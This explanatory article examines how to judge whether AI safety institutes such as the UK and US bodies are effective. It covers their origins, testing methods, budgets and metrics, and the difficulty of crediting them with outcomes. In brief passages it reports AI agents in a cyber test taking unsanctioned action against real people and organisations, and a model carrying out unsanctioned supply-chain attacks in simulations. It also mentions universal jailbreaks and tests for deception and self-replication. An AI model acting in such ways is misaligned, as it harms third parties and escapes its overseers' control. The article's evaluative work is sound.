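# How to judge whether AI safety institutes are effective

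## What are AI safety institutes, and what were they set up to do?

AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models, study the risks those models pose and advise ministers. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Several other governments have followed, under various names and with different duties. Almost none of the institutes can order an AI company to do anything. They rely on companies to provide models for testing, and on ministers, regulators and the companies themselves to act on the results, so any good they do tends to come through decisions that others make.

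The argument for founding the institutes was largely about who did the testing. In 2023, most tests of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) took place inside the companies that built them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which set up the UK institute, wrote in its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that developers followed no common standard and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. DSIT also argued that some tests need secret knowledge that only a state holds, and that governments cannot make good rules for a technology they understand poorly.

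### How the institutes began

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million to build expertise on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, when the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The research team and the chair, Ian Hogarth, carried over. DSIT kept the taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, as separate policy work.

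The US government announced its institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Commerce Department. Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three as a "first wave" because the run-up to the Bletchley summit shaped all of them. They are technical bodies inside government that deal with the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general, and they have no regulatory powers.

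At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes. This agreement led to the Network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore turned an existing research body, its Digital Trust Centre, into its safety institute the same month. Canada had promised C$50 million for one in April, and France had an AI evaluation centre. The EU AI Office, set up in early 2024, has a much broader mandate because it also regulates. China has an AI Safety Network too, but Araujo and colleagues left it out of their count of seven jurisdictions because they saw little government involvement in it and could not tell whether its members would have done the projects on its website anyway.

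### What the UK government asked for in 2023

DSIT said the UK institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute would do this by testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and sharing information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

The tests were to cover four areas. Dual-use capabilities are skills such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Societal impacts include manipulation, biased output and harm to democracy. Tests of system safety and security would probe the safeguards that companies build into their models. Loss of control covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, replicate on its own or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

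DSIT confined the institute's research to questions that universities and companies could not or did not take up. It saw room for a trusted go-between to share information, because competition law and trade secrets limit what rival firms can tell one another. The institute also had an economic aim. Officials hoped that safer AI would lead to wider use of AI in Britain, and that the institute would make the country a hub for safety research.

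DSIT also said that the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Officials expected better information to help governments and companies make better decisions, and expected the tests to give early warning of some of the worst risks. Judged by its own charter, then, the UK institute fails if it does not foresee a model's danger, or foresees it and does not tell the people who could act, but a company releasing a dangerous model does not by itself mean the institute has failed.

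Ministers promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute showed a continuing need for it. DSIT did not say what would count as evidence of that need.

### Research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues found that the first wave of institutes had three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Testing is part of all three, so they don't list it separately. Researchers work out how to test a model, standards turn their methods into procedures that others can follow, and cooperation gets testers access to models and lets governments compare results.

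The institutes' research is mostly practical work on test methods, with some basic safety research and some effort to draw more scientists into the field. Their standards are more prescriptive, because institutes use them to directly influence how companies and other testers behave. The US institute is part of a standards agency, NIST, and has emphasized standards from the start. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model's help. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI since September 2026.) Such guidance is voluntary in the US and Japan, but in the EU standards feed into regulation. The institutes also cooperate with companies and other governments. The UK institute, for instance, housed the secretariat for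 an international report on the state of AI safety science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

By October 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, some analysts already thought the institutes were too specialised, at the expense of fairness and bias or of national competitiveness. Some thought they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. Others worried about their closeness to industry, which Araujo and colleagues judged productive while granting that it might affect impartiality. An institute that needs a company's goodwill to see its next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over its current one.

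### What happens in a pre-release test

Pre-release testing means examining a model before its developer makes it public, and it depends on the developer choosing to grant access. In 2023 leading AI companies pledged to give the UK taskforce priority access to their systems, and the US institute works through voluntary agreements. A company can go back on such a pledge without breaking any law. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* recounts a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. A government spokesperson did not address that claim, but said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release.

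Once testers have access to a model, they measure what it can do by setting it tasks of graded difficulty and counting how many it completes. In computer security, the UK institute's tasks range from apprentice level to problems that may require ten years of experience. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, put success on the apprentice tasks at under 9 per cent in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025. In biology and chemistry, testers compare a model's scores on knowledge tests with those of PhD-level researchers. Knowing the answers isn't enough to do the work, so they also check whether a model helps untrained people succeed at laboratory tasks they couldn't do before.

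Agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) are harder to score. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on how to test agents, gave the example of booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake made along the way, so someone has to review the whole record of steps.

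Testers also time how long it takes them to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. In the UK institute's tests, this time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, which DSIT estimated was a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

DSIT acknowledged in 2023 that testers can underestimate a system's capabilities. Completing a task is good evidence that a model has the skill, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask, and a cleverer or more patient user might do better.

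The last step is to report the findings. The testers work with the developer, who can fix weaknesses before many people use the model. Ministers, regulators and partner governments may also receive the findings, and the institute chooses what to make public. The institute does not pass or fail the model, and the company still decides whether to release it. The UK's Trends Report pools two years of such tests, and DSIT has said it will appear regularly. The US institute stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026.

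### Powers, money and staff

Of these bodies, only the EU AI Office has legal powers. It enforces the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, and has a safety unit that does work like that of the other institutes. In the UK, Feryal Clark was asked about giving the institute statutory powers and replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. The US institute has no founding statute. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

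The table takes the UK institute's official purpose from Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*. The entries for the EU, Japan, Singapore and Canada come from data Araujo and colleagues collected in 2024. These entries are mostly start-up sums, so they are not directly comparable with the annual budgets of the UK and US institutes.

| Body | Legal powers | Money and staff | Purpose or main work |
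|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | None | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI |
| US institute | None | $10 million a year; about a dozen staff in 2024 | Test models, develop voluntary standards, act as industry's contact in government |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the EU AI Act | €46.5 million to set up | Regulate AI, draw up codes of practice, test models |
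| Japan's institute | None | Budget unclear | Test models, develop standards |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | None | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | Research |
| Canada's institute | None | C$50 million | Test models |

The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, gives its budget as £66 million per financial year, which is the figure to use for comparisons. The earlier figure of £100 million was the opening investment in the 2023 taskforce. Araujo and colleagues list it as the institute's funding until 2030, which is too low because DSIT also promised annual funding for the rest of the decade. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million without stating over what period.

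That addition probably explains why some accounts put the total at £240 million and others at £360 million, since the two figures differ by exactly £120 million. If so, both totals cover several years, because £240 million would last between three and four years at £66 million a year. Neither total includes the institute's priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

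The US institute's budget is $10 million a year, the same as in 2024. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, which is consistent with the UK figure of £66 million. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and support.

### New names and changed purposes

Both founding institutes changed their names in 2025. In February Peter Kyle, then the UK's science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. He said in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change", but ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department were handling. In 2023 DSIT had told the institute to test for societal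 impacts including biased output, so this was a real but modest cut. Kyle also added a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models wherever they came from, open or closed. Loss of control stayed within the remit, and he warned in the letter that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

That June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a statement attacking "censorship and regulations". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its core tasks were more or less the same. The center would go on testing models for risks, writing guidance and making voluntary agreements with companies.

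The US institute was renamed again in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the president had ordered the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", and the institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent head. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will alter or mute the findings to suit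 the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

The UK institute has also moved. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and shared out its functions, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) placed the institute in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the spread of AI through the civil service, so the institute still shares a department with officials whose job is to promote the technology. Its duties have grown with the move. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, offered its testing to AI companies and its expertise to other countries. The institute is also to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which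 goes well beyond the support for "greater standardisation" that DSIT planned in 2023.

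## What would count as success, and what is measured now?

An institute can most obviously show that its country still needs it by making people safer. But an institute with no power over companies can do that only through several steps, and most of the figures that institutes publish measure the early steps.

### From money to less harm

An institute's inputs are money, staff, computing power and access to models. It uses these to produce outputs, such as test results, papers, software and briefings. An outcome is a change in what a company or government does as a result. Impact is the change in harm that follows, for example because a cyberattack fails or never happens.

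Suppose a developer gives the UK institute access to a model before release, and testers find a way to make it explain how to produce a toxin. The access is an input and the discovery is an output. If the developer then fixes the safeguard, that is an outcome. The impact depends on whether anyone would otherwise have used the method to make the toxin, which nobody can observe.

Institutes can also influence safety through governments. Ilott and Leung, then the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in their November 2024 review, *Our First Year*, that tests give governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene. They also wrote that companies are ultimately responsible for the safety of their models. So the institute works through ministers and developers, and has no authority over either.

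Any step can fail. Testers may underestimate a model, ministers may ignore a correct warning, and a company may repair a weakness that no one would have exploited. Testing can also create danger. A 2026 incident report on the AI Security Institute's *Blog* describes a routine cyber test in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A full account of an institute's impact would have to subtract any harm from such incidents.

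### Where the five criteria fit

Research output belongs with the outputs, as its name suggests. Policy uptake and industry influence are outcomes, one for each route.

Coordination is harder to classify because it is mainly a way of doing the other things better. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* pointed out that working together uses partners' staff time, capacity and possibly money. A joint test is worth those resources if it saves someone from repeating the work, or if companies and ministers find a shared result harder to dismiss.

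Public trust is an outcome, since it is a change in people outside the institute, but an institute can reduce harm without it. Trust can help an institute keep its funding, and it may encourage people to use AI, which DSIT wanted. But people could also trust an institute that does poor work.

None of the five criteria measures impact. The table gives one output indicator and one outcome indicator for each.

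| Criterion | Output indicator | Outcome indicator | Source of data | How the number could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy uptake | Briefings and reports sent to ministers | Decisions, guidance or laws that rely on a finding | Official papers, parliamentary records, interviews | Ministers may cite a finding to justify a decision they had already made |
| Industry influence | Weaknesses reported to developers | Share of them that developers fix before release | Retests, company records | Developers may fix the easy ones and leave the rest |
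| Research output | Papers, tests and software released | Number of outside teams using them | Citations, download records, surveys of testers | Ten minor papers outscore one important one |
| Public trust | Reports written for the public | Share of people who know of the institute and trust its findings | Surveys that repeat the same questions | Trust may rise without any improvement in the work |
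| Coordination | Joint tests and agreements | Cases where one institute relies on another's results | Records of the Network and its members | Signing an agreement costs little |

An institute can measure its outputs from its own records, but it needs help from companies, ministers or the public to measure outcomes. This partly explains why there is so much less data on outcomes.

The UK institute's blog shows how counting outputs can mislead. It published about 40 posts from the start of 2026 to late October. Some present substantial research, while others announce partnerships with Microsoft or the Australian institute. The report on the escaped agents is also one of the posts, so a serious failure in the institute's own testing would increase its measured research output.

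Outcome figures can also mislead. The time testers need to find a universal jailbreak is one of the better measures, because it bears on how well companies protect their models. DSIT presented the rise from minutes to several hours as a sign of progress. But the figure also depends on the testers' skill. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If testers now break in faster, safeguards will appear to have weakened even though the change came from the institute's improved testing.

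### What the UK government reports

The official account of the UK institute's performance is short. It appears in the annual report and accounts for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026), which cover the department's last full financial year before the government broke it up. Emran Mian, the department's most senior civil servant, credited the institute with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models, publishing its first Frontier AI Trends Report, securing access agreements with the major developers and growing to over 100 technical staff. The staff and agreements are inputs, and the tests and report are outputs. Mian did not name a company or minister who had acted differently because of them. The nearest he came to describing such an effect was calling Inspect, the institute's testing software, an international reference point, but he gave no figures for its use.

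DSIT groups its work under four outcomes and places the institute under "technology you can trust". That outcome has a single key indicator, the share of UK adults who say they encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the previous four weeks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, gets the figure from a survey covering about 50 types of harm. It was 63 per cent in spring 2022, 68 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and 66 per cent in mid-2025.

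This indicator would almost certainly be the same if the institute did not exist, because stopping a model from helping with a chemical weapon does not change how many adults see abuse on social media. It makes more sense for other work under the same heading, such as the Online Safety Act. DSIT said it was updating its indicators to match its revised outcomes, but it gave none for the institute itself.

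DSIT may have had a better measure in private. From April to December 2025 it worked to an Outcome Delivery Plan that was "agreed internally but not published". The plan's three outcomes were economic growth, a more productive government, and empowering citizens, none of which mentions safety. A new Secretary of State then brought in the present four outcomes, so the institute's official heading changed partway through the year under review.

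The department set targets and counted results elsewhere. It wanted gigabit broadband to reach 85 per cent of premises by the end of 2025, and coverage was already 86 per cent in July. It also calculated that Consult, an AI tool that analyses responses to public consultations, had saved 2,418 staff hours across three consultations. Counting the weaknesses the institute reported and those the developers fixed should be no harder, although the developers might object to publication.

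The annual report also lists the department's ten principal risks at the end of the year, including cyberattacks, geopolitical conditions and the possible collapse of a university. The list does not include loss of access to frontier models, even though the institute cannot do most of its work without that access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cited a September letter in which the institute said Anthropic was withholding its Mythos 5.1 model from every organisation outside the US.

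### The institute's ten achievements of 2025

The institute's own account, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), is more detailed. It lists ten achievements from the year Beaumont became director. Two look like inputs, six like outputs and two like outcomes, though sorting them takes some judgement.

The inputs are closer collaboration with AI developers and work to strengthen the institute itself, including its strategy, culture and staff. The collaboration included a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides shared access to data. Such agreements could be evidence of influence on industry, since the companies chose to sign them, but signing doesn't in itself make a model safer.

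The six outputs are:

- the Frontier AI Trends Report
- the tests of more than 30 models, together with new studies such as an experiment on AI persuasion
- new statistical methods for testing
- funding programmes for outside researchers, which drew thousands of proposals
- exercises and briefings to help government plan for new AI capabilities
- the development of the international network into its present form

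If a department rewrote an emergency plan after taking part in one of the exercises, that policy uptake would count as an outcome. Beaumont wrote that the exercises ensure the UK is not caught off guard, but he gave no example of a plan that changed.

The two outcomes are weaknesses that the institute helped to fix and software that other organisations use. Beaumont reported that work with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, and that an exercise with Grey Swan, an AI security company, had identified 62,000 across several sectors. He did not say how many of these vulnerabilities developers fixed, or how many of the fixes held up. He wrote that governments, companies and academics around the world use the software, but did not say how many.

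The evidence gets thinner towards the end of the chain, and the review has none on impact. There are some innocent reasons for this. The institute was only two years old, a year-end blog post is partly meant to encourage staff and recruits, and the details of a security fix may belong to the company that made it. Still, the institute could publish the percentage of reported weaknesses that no longer worked when retested, without naming any company.

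The most quoted output, the number of systems tested, needs careful interpretation. Beaumont wrote that the institute had tested more systems than ever before, but "more than 30" is a running total, which can only go up. Ilott and Leung had reported 16 models in the first year, which leaves at least 15 for the following 13 months or so. That is roughly the same pace, although the technical team had grown from just over 30 people in May 2024 to over 100.

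A fall in the number of models tested would not show that staff had become less productive, because some models are tested more thoroughly than others. Some tests use hundreds of automated questions to get a quick reading of a model. In others, experts on a particular threat examine the model, or researchers compare how well novices complete a dangerous task with and without its help. A model that went through all three kinds of test counts once, as does a model that was only asked the automated questions.

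Some outside praise uses the same material. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) called the UK institute "highly effective". They cited the dozens of vulnerabilities, the spread of its tools, the technical talent it brought into government and the similar bodies that ten other countries had set up. All four supporting links lead to official British websites. Their judgement may well be right, but it doesn't independently confirm the institute's claims.

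### What the US institute reports

The US institute has published a numerical target, but its British counterpart has not. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* has one performance measure for the requested expansion, the number of published reports on tests of frontier models. With the expansion, NIST planned to publish 8 reports in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029, compared with 4 rising to 5 without it.

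This is an output, and it covers a small part of the work. By May 2026, the institute had completed more than 40 tests, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST wanted $11 million of the extra money for rapid testing and only $5 million for research and published reports. A tester who found something alarming and privately told the right agency would not raise the score.

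The institute could also reach the target without publishing anything about an American model. It has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, but in November 2026 its home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A report on that model counts the same toward the target as a report on OpenAI's latest model.

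In March 2026, NIST presented a longer list of activities in slides for its outside advisers, including draft guidelines, roughly 400 responses to a request for views on the security of AI agents, and a consortium of more than 290 organisations (NIST, 2026). All of these are inputs or outputs. NIST ended the slides by asking the advisers how to engage outside groups, which areas of AI to add, and how to speed up partnerships and recruitment, but it did not ask how it could tell whether the work was making a difference.

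NIST mentioned outcomes when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. It said that such agreements support "driving voluntary product improvements" and give government a clear understanding of AI capabilities. It did not describe any of the improvements.

### Expertise inside government

The five criteria don't cover one of DSIT's original aims, which was for the government to understand the technology well enough to make rules for it. On that view, employing people who understand frontier models is a result in itself, even in a year when no minister acts on a test result.

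Policy uptake concerns the use of particular findings, but governments also need people who can answer questions that no one has tested. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described how governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026, after AI models uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP. In an emergency like that, a minister needs someone in government who can explain how serious it is.

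The UK has clearly gained technical staff. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair recalled that the department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Such people are expensive to hire. In the US, NIST's request for 34 new posts budgeted roughly $144,000 to $169,000 a year for each research scientist. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that the UK institute had attracted its researchers despite paying less than private companies.

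Headcount is a weak indicator of expertise, however, because ministers can employ experts and ignore them. Knowing who asks for their advice would be more useful. In September 2026 the government gave one of the institute's leaders a second job as security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the Prime Minister, whose office published the letter the next day. Both events suggest that the institute can reach senior people, but neither is evidence that they follow its advice.

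Expertise can also move around government. According to CNA, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the plan to move three senior US officials out of the institute. The move would reduce the institute's staff, but the government would keep the officials' expertise and might listen to them more. If they left for an AI company instead, the government would lose their expertise too. A good indicator would therefore track individuals, for example by counting how many of an institute's technical recruits still work anywhere in government three years after being hired.

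### How secrecy buys access and costs publication

An institute can do well on one criterion at the expense of another, most clearly when it gains access to models by keeping its findings confidential. According to NIST's slides, its memoranda with AI companies provide for privileged access to models before and after release, permission to attack them in ways that the normal terms of service forbid, and confidential sharing of the results so that companies can improve their safeguards. Developers often also supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. A company would be very unlikely to hand over such a model if it expected the results to be made public.

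Secrecy probably helps an institute influence companies, because testers see more and companies can fix problems quietly. It hurts research output, since other scientists cannot check or build on tests they never see, and gives the public less reason to trust the institute. It also makes the institute's success harder to judge. An institute's most useful achievement might be persuading a company to delay a release, but the agreement that made this possible may also prevent outsiders from hearing about it.

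Some of the secrecy is for public safety rather than to protect companies' interests. Ilott and Leung explained that the UK institute cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would be dangerous whoever owned the model.

The UK institute publishes pooled results in the Trends Report and selected findings on named models, including unflattering ones. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models had. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper that grades several approaches to AI governance, rates the institute's accountability as "adequate" and finds it more transparent than any voluntary regime.

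Discretion does not guarantee access to models either. The Indian Express noted reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. If so, the British lost access for reasons that had little to do with what they published. A British minister later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

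### Why one league table would not work

These indicators are a poor basis for ranking the institutes because they count different things. The UK institute reports how many models it has tested (more than 30), while the US institute reports how many tests it has run (more than 40). A model that the US institute tested both before and after release could therefore count twice. The US institute has the higher raw figure, with a fraction of the UK institute's funding.

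The institutes' budgets are also changing. DSIT's research budget for the four years from 2026–27 includes £240 million for its institute, an average of £60 million a year before the extra money ministers announced in October. In the US, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a request to raise the institute's funding from $11 million to $28 million. (NIST's budget submission gives $27 million because it measures the increase from a base already adjusted for inflation.) Dividing each institute's output by its budget would not make the ranking fair, because a quick automated test and a long study with human volunteers would still each count as one output.

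Differences in legal powers make the comparison even harder. If a company changes a model because the EU AI Office can enforce a law against it, the office shares the credit with the legislators who wrote the law. A company that makes the same change after talking with the UK institute does so voluntarily. Both cases would score the same on industry influence, even though they are very different kinds of success.

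Some of the institutes' aims conflict. The US institute's remit includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", while the EU AI Office exists partly to regulate those technologies. If the US persuaded the EU to drop a rule, the US institute could count that as policy uptake, but the EU office might have to count it as a failure.

It makes more sense to judge each institute against its own remit and past performance. Where two institutes do the same job, outsiders can also compare their work directly. For example, the UK and US institutes jointly assessed the cyber skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and a reviewer with access to both teams' work could check which found more, and at what cost.

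## Why is it hard to tell what an institute has caused?

Suppose the UK institute published the outcome figures it now leaves out, and they showed that developers had fixed nine in ten of the weaknesses it reported. Readers still would not know what those developers would have done if the institute had never existed. An institute's effect is the difference between what happened and this counterfactual.

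According to the *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's official guidance on evaluating public programmes, reviewers normally estimate what would have happened without a programme by comparing people, places or periods it reached with those it did not. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the programme, so a clear difference between two large groups almost certainly comes from the programme. An AI safety institute can meet almost none of the conditions for such a comparison, which are good data, two groups that are alike, and an effect big enough to stand out from ordinary variation.

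### No comparison group

About a dozen institutes exist, nearly all of them young. A dozen might be enough to study if they worked separately, but they deal with the same few companies, which release much the same models everywhere. If a developer repairs a safeguard because of the UK institute, people in countries with no institute get the repaired model too. Comparing countries with and without institutes could therefore show no difference even if the institutes had done a lot of good.

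Comparing companies that give testers access with companies that refuse also fails, because access is voluntary. The companies that agree are probably the ones that already took safety more seriously, so their models might be safer even if the institute had no effect.

An institute could in theory create its own comparison by choosing at random which models get a full test. But the UK institute has reported testing only a little over 30 models in all, which is too few to reliably detect even a large benefit. Suppose 40 per cent of untested models turned out to have a grave flaw after release, and testing halved this to 20 per cent. With 15 models in each group, a standard statistical test would miss the difference more than three times out of four. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 80 models in each group. Random selection would also sometimes leave the most worrying model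 of the year untested, which ministers would be unlikely to accept.

### Harms that never happen

Reviewers cannot count the attacks that an institute prevents, and rare disasters are especially hard to learn from. If the chance of a catastrophe involving AI were 2 per cent a year without institutes and 1 per cent with them, the reduction would easily justify their cost. Yet the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be about 97 per cent with the institutes and 94 per cent without them, so three such years would be hardly any evidence either way. Even a catastrophe in that time would only double the odds that the institutes had made no difference. Reviewers therefore have to argue from more common events earlier in the causal chain, such as repaired safeguards.

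### Secret findings and changing goals

Testers get access to models by keeping information confidential, but this also hides basic facts a reviewer needs, such as which models were tested. The Indian Express noted that the British minister who confirmed the tests of Gemini 4 Argon did not specify all the other models tested. Without a full list, an outsider cannot separate tested models from untested ones to compare them.

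The institutes' goals have also changed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* identifies two shifts in the UK institute's mandate within 15 months, first from broad AI safety towards national security, and then a formal change when the institute was renamed. A reviewer using the 2023 charter would mark the institute down for dropping its work on bias, while one using the 2025 remit would not consider that work at all. It is fairest to judge each period by the goals then in force, but this splits a three-year record into periods too short to show a trend.

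Some of this change was unavoidable. The AI Security Institute wrote on its first anniversary that there had been "no playbook" for such a body, and a good institute has to adjust to new models. But this makes reviewers' work harder, because the UK government considers experiments less feasible when a programme keeps adapting.

### Others pushing the same way

A reviewer doesn't always need a comparison group. The UK government's guidance gives the example of a project that brings water to a village. If people there then spend less time fetching water, the project is the reason, because nothing else would have changed.

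It is hard to credit an institute with an improvement in AI safety because many others may have pushed for the same change. When a developer strengthens a safeguard, the change may have been prompted by its own testers, US officials, a non-profit group, a large customer, or a journalist who got the model to do something embarrassing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see growing competition for the UK institute from other public bodies and American non-profits. More testers may make models safer, but they also make it harder to tell what any one of them contributed.

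Reviewers have the same difficulty separating the effects of several building projects in one town. The UK government suggests that the strongest evidence may then come from judging the projects' combined effect. For AI, reviewers would ask what all outside testing has achieved, which is probably an easier question. But a British minister still wouldn't know whether the UK institute deserves its £66 million a year.

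### Forty weaknesses: a worked example

Suppose an institute reports that it found 40 serious weaknesses in a company's models before release. How many of them would everyone else have missed?

| | Company tests fairly well | Company tests very well |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses the institute reported | 40 | 40 |
| Company would have found anyway | 24 | 32 |
| Another outside tester would have found | 6 | 6 |
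| Added by the institute | 10 | 2 |

Suppose an institute helps a company find 34 weaknesses in its model. If the company would have found 24 of them by itself, the institute's contribution is 10. If it would have found 32, the contribution is 2. The press release would be the same in both cases, but raising the estimate of what the company would have found by a third cuts the institute's contribution by four-fifths.

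The UK institute has reported "dozens" of real vulnerabilities, but nobody publishes how many of them the company already knew about, so an outsider can't tell whether most were new to it. The company could help by sealing a list of the weaknesses it knows about before it opens the institute's report. A reviewer could then count how many appear in both.

Even a sealed list could make an institute look more or less useful than it is. If a company cuts back its own testing because a government will do the work for free, its list will be short and the institute will get too much credit. If the company instead tests harder because it doesn't want officials to find problems first, it will find weaknesses it would otherwise have missed. The institute deserves some credit for those, but they would count as the company's own on the sealed list.

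Neither tester gets credit for the six weaknesses in the third row. The institute gets none because the other tester would have found them, and the other tester gets none because the institute did find them. In the first column, the two testers together caught 16 weaknesses that the company would have missed. Judging each tester alone credits the institute with 10 and the other tester with none, which leaves out the six even though somebody outside the company had to find them. A reviewer should therefore report both the 10 and the 16.

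Counting also gives every weakness equal weight. Suppose a reviewer instead gives an ordinary serious weakness one point and a flaw that could help someone make a biological weapon 20 points. If all ten additions in the first column are ordinary, they score 10. If one of the two in the second column is the dangerous kind, those two score 21, and the institute with fewer additions ranks higher. The weights are a judgement, though, and a reviewer who gave the dangerous flaw five points would get the opposite ranking.

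The table also leaves out timing. Suppose the company in the second column would have found 16 of its 32 weaknesses only a month after release. The institute still "added" just two, because the table shows only whether someone would have found each weakness, not when. But the institute also kept 16 weaknesses away from the public for a month each.

### Contribution analysis

When reviewers can't run experiments, they can write down how a programme should lead to its results, look for evidence at each step, and try to rule out other causes. Such methods can show that a programme helped, and often how, but the UK government warns that they don't give a precise estimate of how much. They suit an institute whose remit changes and whose effects are hard to separate from everyone else's.

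Contribution analysis is one of the best-known methods for judging a programme's effect. John Mayne, an adviser who had worked for Canada's Auditor General, explained it in 2008 in *Contribution Analysis*, a short brief for ILAC, an agricultural research initiative. He thought it might be impossible, or even meaningless, to determine how far a programme had caused an outcome that many things influence. But he thought managers could usually answer the more modest question of whether it was reasonable to conclude that the programme had made a difference.

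To do so, a reviewer sets out the question and the programme's theory of change, meaning the steps by which it should work and the assumptions behind each. The reviewer then assembles the existing evidence into a "contribution story", collects new evidence about its weakest links, and revises the story. The reviewer can conclude that the programme contributed only if four conditions are met. The theory must be plausible, and at least some of the main people involved must accept it. The planned activities must have taken place. The expected results must have followed. Finally, the reviewer must have examined the other influences and either ruled them out or accounted for their contribution.

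For example, it is hard to tell whether the UK institute has made models more difficult to jailbreak. In theory, its testers find a way around the safeguards, the developer fixes it, and later attackers need more time and skill. The institute certainly ran the tests, and its testers did need longer to break newer models. It is less clear that the tests led to the improvement, because the companies' own security teams were also at work. A reviewer should therefore spend most of the effort on that question, by interviewing the engineers who fixed the safeguards and checking what else prompted the fixes.

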